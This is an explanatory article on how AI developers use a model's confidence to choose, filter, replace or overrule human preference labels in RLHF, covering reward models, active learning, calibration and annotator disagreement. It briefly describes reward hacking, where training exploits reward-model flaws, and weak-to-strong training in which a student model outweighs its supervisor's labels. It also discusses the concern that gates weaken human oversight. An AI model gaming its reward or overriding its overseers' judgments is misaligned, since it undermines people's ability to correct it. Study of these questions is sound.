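# Letting a model's confidence decide which human feedback it learns from

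## How models learn from human feedback, and the four points where confidence can decide

Many AI systems, including the leading chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from human judgments. People pick the better of two outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. These judgments cost money and contain mistakes, so developers often use a model's own confidence to limit how many they collect or to clean up the ones they have. They can use it to decide which cases people judge, which judgments stay in the training data, and when a model's answer replaces a person's.

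Developers mainly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a second model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

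### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. In one pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, and explain that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

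Unlike the South African question, many prompts have no single right answer. People give their preferences under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these preferences as ground truth, since two reasonable annotators may disagree. In what we will call the 70/30 case, 100 people read the same question with a short answer and a detailed one, both accurate, and 70 prefer the short one. The other 30 want something different from an answer and have made no mistake.

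A reward model turns such labels into scores. Developers usually build one from a language model, replacing its final layer with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and response. The link between rewards and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

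Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. The size of the gap, or margin, is the simplest measure of the model's confidence, though entropy and the spread of predictions across an ensemble of models are common alternatives.

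Training adjusts the rewards to make the collected labels probable. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the model already gives the short answer a reward 2 higher than the detailed answer, the loss is 0.13 for a label that prefers the short answer and 2.13 for one that prefers the detailed answer. The label's pull on this reward gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite label, so it is 0.12 when the label agrees with the model and 0.88 when it disagrees. A label that contradicts a fairly confident model therefore pulls about seven times as hard as one that agrees. This makes the label especially harmful if it is a mistake and especially useful if it corrects a real error, but the model's confidence alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

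With all 100 labels from the 70/30 case, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.70, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. A reward model can therefore keep some record of a split. But if the developer stores only the majority's choice, the 30 minority labels are lost and training on the pair keeps widening the gap. Even the full set of labels yields only one score per answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on how developers sample the comparisons, the label model and the loss. Choosing which labels to include therefore partly determines whose preferences count.

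### From rewards to a language model

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its starting version. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two versions differ in the responses they produce, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price, training can find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model and that people would not actually like.

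Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and showed that its best solution fixes the reward in terms of the language model itself. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals $\beta \log\,[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$, that is, how much likelier the response has become since training began. The leftover term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, because both responses share a prompt. Developers can then train the language model directly on preference pairs, with the loss

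$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

in which $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The quantity in the large brackets is again a reward gap, so a model trained this way has a margin too, and developers can use it in the same ways.

### Four forms of confidence gate

A confidence gate is a rule that uses a model's confidence to decide whether developers request, keep, reweight or replace a human label. The gate can act at four points.

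A model's confidence can decide which cases people label, which researchers call active learning. In a recent example from Google DeepMind, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small reward networks predicts the preference for every pair of responses, and the pair on which the predictions vary most is the one that gets labeled. In the experiments, a larger reward model stood in for people and supplied the labels. One prompt asks for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The predictions vary least on "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", a pair where a person's choice would teach the model almost nothing. They vary most on "positive" against "Neutral."

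The survey by Liu and colleagues sets out the standard model, in which the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one answer winning. That product peaks at 0.25 for an even contest and falls to about 0.1 at a reward gap of 2 and about 0.02 at a gap of 4. Information also depends on how much the two responses differ in the features the model uses, so an even contest between near-identical answers still provides little information.

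A gate can also act on labels that already exist. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, mostly by checking labels in public datasets against models. In the large-scale stage of their pipeline, a pair stays as it is if the current reward model gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, a group of language models decides. They also tried swapping the winner and loser in discarded pairs and putting those pairs back in. Since a label passes at 0.51, the test measures whether the model agrees with the label more than how confident it is. The team had put the pairs with original human labels into an earlier stage, but the rule doesn't depend on where a label came from. Gentler versions keep a suspect label in the data but give it less weight.

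When nobody has labelled a case, a model can supply the label, which is called a pseudo-label. Developers usually train a teacher model on labelled cases, then train a student model on the teacher's answers to unlabelled ones. Typically, the student learns from an answer only if the teacher assigns it a probability above a threshold, such as 0.95. The remaining cases are left for a person to label or dropped.

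The fourth form overrules a label that a supervisor did provide. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models at OpenAI on labels from much weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. This is weak-to-strong training, and one of their methods lets the student hold to its own answer against the label. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the loss as

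$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \tilde{y}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the supervisor's label, $f(x)$ the student's prediction, $\hat{f}(x)$ the answer the student currently favours, and CE the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for missing a target. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0 and rises during training to a preset maximum. When student and supervisor disagree, the two terms add up to a single blended target. At $\gamma = 0.75$, that target puts 75% on the student's own answer and 25% on the supervisor's. Below $\gamma = 0.5$ the supervisor's label still gets the larger share.

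| What the gate does | When it usually acts | What it might do with the 70/30 case |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses cases for people to label | The model is unsure | Send the pair to more annotators, because the prediction stays well short of certainty |
| Keeps, reweights or flips existing labels | The model is sure | Keep the 70 labels for the short answer and drop, discount or reverse the other 30 |
| Supplies a missing label | The model is sure | Record "short preferred" without asking any of the 100 |
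| Overrules a supervisor's label | The model is sure | Train the student towards the short answer although the supervisor, like the 30, chose the detailed one |

"Confidence-based selection" can therefore mean either of two opposite policies. A developer choosing cases for annotators will want the pair with a predicted probability of 0.52 and skip the one at 0.97, whereas a developer cleaning or extending a dataset will trust the model on the 0.97 pair and hesitate over the other. Evidence that one policy works or does damage does not necessarily apply to the other.

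Some systems do both at once. In the earlier stage of the Skywork pipeline, the reward model's confidence determines how many new pairs to fetch. For each pair that people have verified, the pipeline looks up similar unverified ones: eight if the reward model gets the verified pair wrong, four if it gets it right with a probability of 0.6, and one if it gets it right with a probability of 0.9. The pipeline fetches more pairs where confidence is low, as in active learning, but language models then label them, using human-labelled examples as a guide.

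### From ensemble disagreement to current pipelines

Query selection has been part of modern RLHF from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted an ensemble of reward predictors, each on a different resampling of the data, and asked people about the clips on which the predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that, ideally, one would rank queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

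Their work also includes a less obvious precursor to label filtering. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the choice is easy. Every label stays in the dataset, but this assumption changes the loss so that labels the model considers very improbable have a weaker pull. A confident model therefore learns less from people who disagree with it. For a label that contradicts a reward gap of 5, the pull drops from 0.99 to about 0.11.

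Researchers began applying RLHF to language models in 2019, by Lambert's account. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-step recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous the same year. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no benefit from ensemble-based query selection over random sampling. *S-EPOA* (2024), on robot-style tasks, offered one reason this kind of selection can fail, which is that ensembles tend to disagree about pairs of nearly equal value, and people may struggle to tell those apart.

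Later work has mostly tried to measure uncertainty better. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) dropped the ensemble and instead fit a bell curve around the trained values of the reward model's last layer, about 512 parameters, using the curve's width to measure uncertainty. Their selection rule favors both uncertain comparisons and comparisons between strong answers, so active learning does not always select for uncertainty alone. Asghari and colleagues kept an ensemble but limited it to small networks on top of a shared language model, and report needing far fewer labels with simulated feedback.

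The gates that rely on confidence came to language-model training from other sources. Pseudo-labels were already common in semi-supervised learning when Burns and colleagues adapted a related confidence loss to learning from weak supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from that loss. By 2025, a single pipeline such as Skywork's could use confidence to find cases, choose which labels to keep, and send contested ones to other models.

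### Three charges

One objection to confidence gates is that they entrench bias. If a model is confidently wrong about some kind of case, a gate may direct reviewers away from those cases or discard the labels that would have corrected the model. But a gate that selects cases the model is unsure about might find errors sooner than random sampling would.

Another objection is that gates hide minority judgments. A reward model that predicts the short answer will win can't easily distinguish the 30 people who wanted detail from 30 people who clicked the wrong button. Some of the labels that gates remove are wrong clicks, so the dispute is partly about whether anyone can separate mistakes from minority preferences.

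The remaining objection is that confidence gates weaken human oversight, because people judge fewer cases and the model they supervise helps choose them. Defenders can answer that human attention is scarce anyway, and that an hour spent on a hard case may give people more control than an hour spent confirming easy ones.

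## What confidence measures, and why annotators disagree

Every confidence gate depends on an assumption about what the model's confidence means. Developers who send a pair to more annotators because the model is unsure about it assume that the model lacks data, while those who drop a label because the model assigns it low probability assume that the label is a mistake. Whether either assumption holds depends on how the gate measures confidence and why annotators disagree.

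### Margin, entropy and ensemble variance

The margin, $|r_A - r_B|$, determines how far $p$, the predicted probability that A wins, lies from 0.5. Entropy measures how evenly the prediction is spread over the options:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy equals 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.88 at 0.70, 0.47 at 0.90 and 0.19 at 0.97. With two responses, a larger margin always means lower entropy, so the two measures rank pairs in the same order. With three or more options, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have a smaller margin between the top two than 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but they also have lower entropy (1.07 bits compared with 1.5).

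Both numbers can come from a single model, and a model trained a little differently might have given another answer. Ensemble variance captures this. If $p_k$ is the probability from the $k$-th of $K$ models, then

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k, \qquad V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} (p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

Some researchers measure the variance of the rewards instead, but this can overstate disagreement, because adding a constant to all of one model's rewards changes none of its preferences. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same small language model on the same preference data. The variance of the ten rewards for an identical response averaged above 4 on each of four test sets, but some of that variance may come from constant offsets between the models. To avoid this problem, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward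 models, uses a training penalty that keeps an ensemble's rewards centred on zero. Measuring the variance of the probabilities also avoids it.

*RewardUQ* tested four designs, including ensembles of small networks and a Bayesian last layer like the one Cercola and colleagues used. None was best across all datasets and model sizes. The choice of starting model mattered more than the design.

### Doubt that more labels would remove

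Suppose two ensembles of five reward models score the same pair. In the first, all five models predict 0.5. In the second, they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, so a gate based on the margin or entropy of the average prediction would treat them alike. But the variance of the predictions is 0 for the first ensemble and 0.128 for the second.

A short identity shows what the variance adds:

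$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k) + V$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about one person's answer, which is 0.25 in both cases. The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the individual models' predictions. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain with unlimited data. The second term estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. For the first ensemble, all 0.25 is in the aleatoric term, while for the second, 0.122 is in the aleatoric term and 0.128 is in the epistemic term.

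More labels help only in the second case. Those five models disagree because the data so far are compatible with several answers, and labels on this pair and similar ones would rule some out. In the first case, new labels should only confirm an even split. This is why many active-learning rules select pairs with high ensemble variance rather than a small margin.

This separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is only as good as the ensemble. Its members usually share a pretrained model and most of their training data, so they can make the same mistakes. All five might predict 0.5 because none has learned the feature that people care about, in which case labels would help even though the variance is zero. Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the model receives as input. If the input identified the annotator and included their past preferences, many evenly split pairs would become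 predictable.

A more direct way to measure how divided people are is to ask several of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two quantities separately, with one formula for the spread across an ensemble and another for the spread across several people's ratings of the same action. The second formula can't be used on a dataset with only one label per pair.

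### Calibrated to what?

A gate with a threshold of 0.95 assumes that 0.95 means something. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, and researchers usually report its failure as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

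where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the pairs where it claims about 95%, that bin contributes an error of 0.15, weighted by its size.

ECE varies widely among reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for its baseline on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 5.2% for its best model, which learns probabilities over quality grades. *WildReward* (2026) gets below 3% by passing the margin through a fitted curve, $\sigma(a \times \text{margin} + b)$. It fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, so the result doesn't show how well the curve would work on new kinds of prompts. Low ECE is also not enough for a gate, because a model that gives 0.7 to every pair and is right 70% of the time is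 perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which pairs to check.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as correct when people disagree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a model that perfectly predicts how people's votes split. On pairs with a 70/30 split, its confidence would always be 0.70, but its answers would match the majority label every time, giving an ECE of 0.30. Reducing the ECE to zero would require 100% confidence, which would misrepresent how divided people are.

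One remedy is to define the right answer as the probability that a randomly chosen member of some population prefers response B, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained language models that act as judges to state this probability. For one model, the mean squared error fell to 0.076, from 0.116 when they took confidence from its raw output probabilities. The training labels came from Google's Gemini model answering as randomly drawn personas, so the results show that a judge can learn to match a distribution of preferences, but not that it would match real people. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) also scores predictions against the full distribution of annotators' labels, but uses a version of ECE in which the "correct" label is drawn from that distribution.

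*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the share of judges who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. If eleven people each answer a factual question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. With a hundred people, it is almost certainly right. A model should therefore assign a probability far above 70% to an answer that 70% of people give when asked who is president. But when people choose between a short answer and a detailed one, there may be no correct choice, only the fact that 70% prefer one of them. Preference datasets contain both kinds of question and usually don't label them.

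### A model's doubts and an annotator's doubts

Annotators' confidence is different from the model's. For *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), six people compared 150 pairs of AI agents' conversations, with three people judging each pair, and marked each choice as a guess (0), a leaning (1) or certain (2). Two language models then filtered out any pair where they disagreed with the pipeline's label. That label matched the human majority on 85% of the 104 remaining pairs, compared with 73% of the full set. But the annotators' average confidence was only 0.02 higher on the remaining pairs than on the full set. The models had removed many bad labels without particularly removing the pairs that people found hard.

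People's confidence also differs from their agreement with each other. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025), annotators agreed only moderately on which conversations were manipulative (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the paper notes that annotators can be confident in their own judgment while disagreeing with each other. A review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) finds that annotators' stated confidence is usually reliable, except that unskilled annotators tend to overrate themselves. How strongly a model favours an answer, how sure each person is, and how far people agree are therefore three separate quantities, and a developer can't simply infer one from another.

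### What annotators disagree about

The most detailed study of why preference labels conflict is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the individual annotations from two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference in ratings as the preference for each of about 12,000 pairs. Both datasets had previously been available only with combined labels, and the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

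A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

To find out why, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and defined ten categories of causes. Three team members then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

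| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: one refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

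Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Another prompt is underspecified: it tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other just prints the server's command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as complexity, length and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, and they concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error.

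The evidence is stronger for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. The samples are small, and the authors agreed only moderately about causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). More importantly, the "errors" row refers to errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The taxonomy has no category for annotators who skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. Any two responses are likely to differ in length or format, so someone looking for a sensible reason for a careless label will often find one. The study shows that reasonable grounds for disagreement are common, but it can't establish how many annotators acted on them.

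### Reward models on divided pairs

If divided pairs reliably got small margins, a gate could at least tell them from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and checking them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart where they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on those with sharp conflict, which is much closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

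They also found that a small margin was not a useful sign that people disagreed about a pair. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a small margin as the sign of division, standard Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two large published reward models did no better, at 0.40 and 0.49.

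On MultiPref, training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made the model less confident overall, but no better at predicting where annotators would disagree. The average predicted probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties, while AUROC stayed below 0.5.

Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge given a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they diverged. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

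Zhang and colleagues' solution was to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, instead of a single number. In training, a difference in sampled rewards below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match the mix of labels that annotators gave. To flag a pair that divided annotators, it compares the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. On MultiPref this raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the whole spread of 1-to-5 ratings raised it from 0.489 to 0.648, but lowered accuracy by about two points. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable, but a detector that ranks a divided pair above an agreed one 62% of the time would still make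 many mistakes if used to decide which feedback a model learns from.

Distributional reward models also have a mathematical limit, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If rewards follow bell curves, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

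where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this unchanged. Win-or-lose votes therefore can't distinguish a large difference in quality that people judge very variably from a small one that they judge consistently. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs between slight and significant preferences supply a scale that bare votes lack. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels per response, for whether it clears a low bar and a high bar, and prove that these are enough to pin down both quantities. For models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73% to between 78% and 82%. The extra labels came from other AI models, however, so the resulting variances partly reflect those models' scoring rather than human disagreement.

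A bell curve also has only one peak, so it poorly describes a population divided into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) does not assume a single peak, and reports that its predicted distributions have several peaks more often on examples where human ratings are more polarised.

### When annotators disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that a label is evidence of a preference, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often isn't. They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

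Some of the evidence comes from PRISM, where people score responses on a 100-point scale and sometimes see the same exchange more than once. The strictest test counted only cases where the prompt, response and model were the same and one annotator's scores were at least 15 points apart. There were 44 such cases, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator saw a user write "Hello" and the model reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

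Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. Another 14 were "constructed" preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. Four looked like inattention, and one like a real but unsettled view.

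These cases show that annotators sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also rests on the researchers' reading of each exchange. PRISM's scores are holistic ratings of turns within whole conversations, so the same greeting might have followed different exchanges. The paper's broader rates depend heavily on which pairs count as comparable. The rate was 20% among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM, but 55% in a much larger pool matched on prompt similarity.

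The second dataset, PluriHarms, has a clearer total from which to calculate rates of inconsistency. Annotators rated how harmful various requests were, including three pairs that differed only in wording. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

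Annotators whose ratings varied more within a theme of harm also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency wasn't just random. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This measure of inconsistency may be too harsh, since requests within one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

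Direct retests of preference pairs are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is hard to tell from chance. Suppose that everyone has a fixed preference and departs from it 20% of the time, independently in each session. Their two answers would then match in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. On that simple model, people with exactly the same preference would still split 80/20.

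Annotators are more consistent on some tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that individual annotators were highly consistent when they rated the same two responses again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. But they were rating how similar the responses were, which may be easier to judge consistently than their relative quality.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because people can have real differences in taste and also report them unreliably. Separating these two sources of disagreement requires labels from several people on the same pair, plus repeat labels from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used preference datasets lack the repeats. Even repeat labels won't reveal every problem, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent while answering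 a different question from the one the developer had in mind.

### Reading a contested label

| What a developer observes | What could explain it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction near 0.5, ensemble agrees | Divided people, near-identical responses, or a shared blind spot | Labels from several people on that pair |
| Prediction near 0.5, ensemble split | Too little data on such pairs | More labels on similar pairs |
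| Strong prediction, contrary label | A slip, a minority judgment or a model error | The same annotator again, then others |
| Annotators split | Different tastes, different readings of the prompt, missed errors or unstable answers | Repeat labels and stated reasons |

The chance that a dissenting label is a mistake depends on how the labels split and how reliable the annotators are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which means that 5% of labels choose the option the annotator doesn't prefer. If labels on a pair split 95/5, such mistakes would account for all of the dissent. At 90/10, they would account for about half. At 70/30, they would account for only 12%, and the other dissenting labels would reflect real preferences. But if people depart from their preferences 20% of the time, as in the simple model of the three-day retest, more than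 half of the dissenting labels at 70/30 would be mistakes.

So a developer has some reason to distrust a single annotator who disagrees with a large majority, and much less reason when the vote is close. But a confidence gate usually has only a model's prediction of the vote, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided people as on pairs that didn't.

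## Asking people only about cases where the model is unsure

Several annotators per pair, some of them asked twice, would answer many of the questions that a reward model's prediction leaves open. Few developers can pay for that on every pair. Active learning spends a limited budget on the pairs that should teach the model most. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the process for preference data as a loop:

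1. Language models write several candidate responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores the candidates and estimates how uncertain each score is.
3. A query rule uses those numbers to pick two responses per prompt.
4. An annotator chooses the better one.
5. The developer updates the reward model with the new labels and moves on to the next batch.

Step 2 is hard to do well for large networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) calls it a key challenge and reduces the computation needed by tracking uncertainty in only a small subspace of the network's weights. Step 3 determines what people see. Some systems also choose which prompts to have labeled, or which annotator to ask.

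### What each query rule sends to people

Suppose an annotator has time to label only one of three pairs. For each pair, the reward model estimates the reward gap with a standard deviation $s$, which shrinks as annotators label similar pairs.

- The divided pair has a gap of 0 and $s = 0.1$. Many people have labelled pairs like it, and they split evenly.
- The unfamiliar pair has a gap of 1 and $s = 1.5$. The model has seen little like it.
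- The lopsided pair has a gap of 5 and $s = 2$. Data are scarce here too, but one response is almost certainly better.

Entropy and small-margin rules both choose pairs on which people are evenly split. They keep choosing similar pairs because more labels leave the model's prediction near 50/50.

Ensemble variance behaves differently. The variance of the predicted probability is approximately $[p(1-p)]^2 s^2$. The divided pair scores low because $s$ is tiny, and the lopsided pair scores low because $p(1-p)$ is tiny. The rule therefore picks the unfamiliar pair, and stops picking it once the ensemble members agree.

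Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took their rule from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements. If $d_i$ is the difference between two responses' features in the reward model's last layer, the labels on a set of pairs carry the Fisher information

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

The inverse of this matrix approximates the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, so a larger determinant means a tighter estimate. A D-optimal rule picks the batch of pairs with the largest determinant. In the version that counts earlier labels, one extra pair multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)s^2$, where $p(1-p)s^2$ is 0.0025 for the divided pair, 0.44 for the unfamiliar one and 0.03 for the lopsided one. The determinant is computed over the whole batch, so near-duplicates add little to it, whereas an entropy rule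 scores each pair separately and can fill a batch with copies of the same question.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label. The prompts were about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a large pool, and a published reward model supplied the labels. The two D-optimal rules recovered the reward model's rankings best and varied least between runs. They also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. However, the method treats the last layer's features as fixed. Liu, Shi and Sun caution in their survey that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

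Other rules look for large gaps. The maximum-difference rule picks the pair with the largest gap, which makes some sense if the aim is to find excellent responses and not to predict every comparison. In 2024 Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues proposed combining entropy with the model's certainty about which response wins, and later work cites this proposal for two opposite rules. Shen and colleagues interpret the certainty part as a preference for the largest gap, while the baseline in *CoAct* (2026) selects the pairs with the lowest certainty.

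| Query rule | Choice among the three pairs | What annotators mostly see |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or small margin | Divided | Contested cases, including ones the model has already learned |
| Ensemble variance | Unfamiliar | Cases the model has not learned |
| D-optimal design | Unfamiliar | Varied cases the model has not learned, especially close ones |
| Interval width minus gap | Unfamiliar | Cases whose winner is still in doubt |
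| Maximum difference | Lopsided | Cases on which most people should agree |

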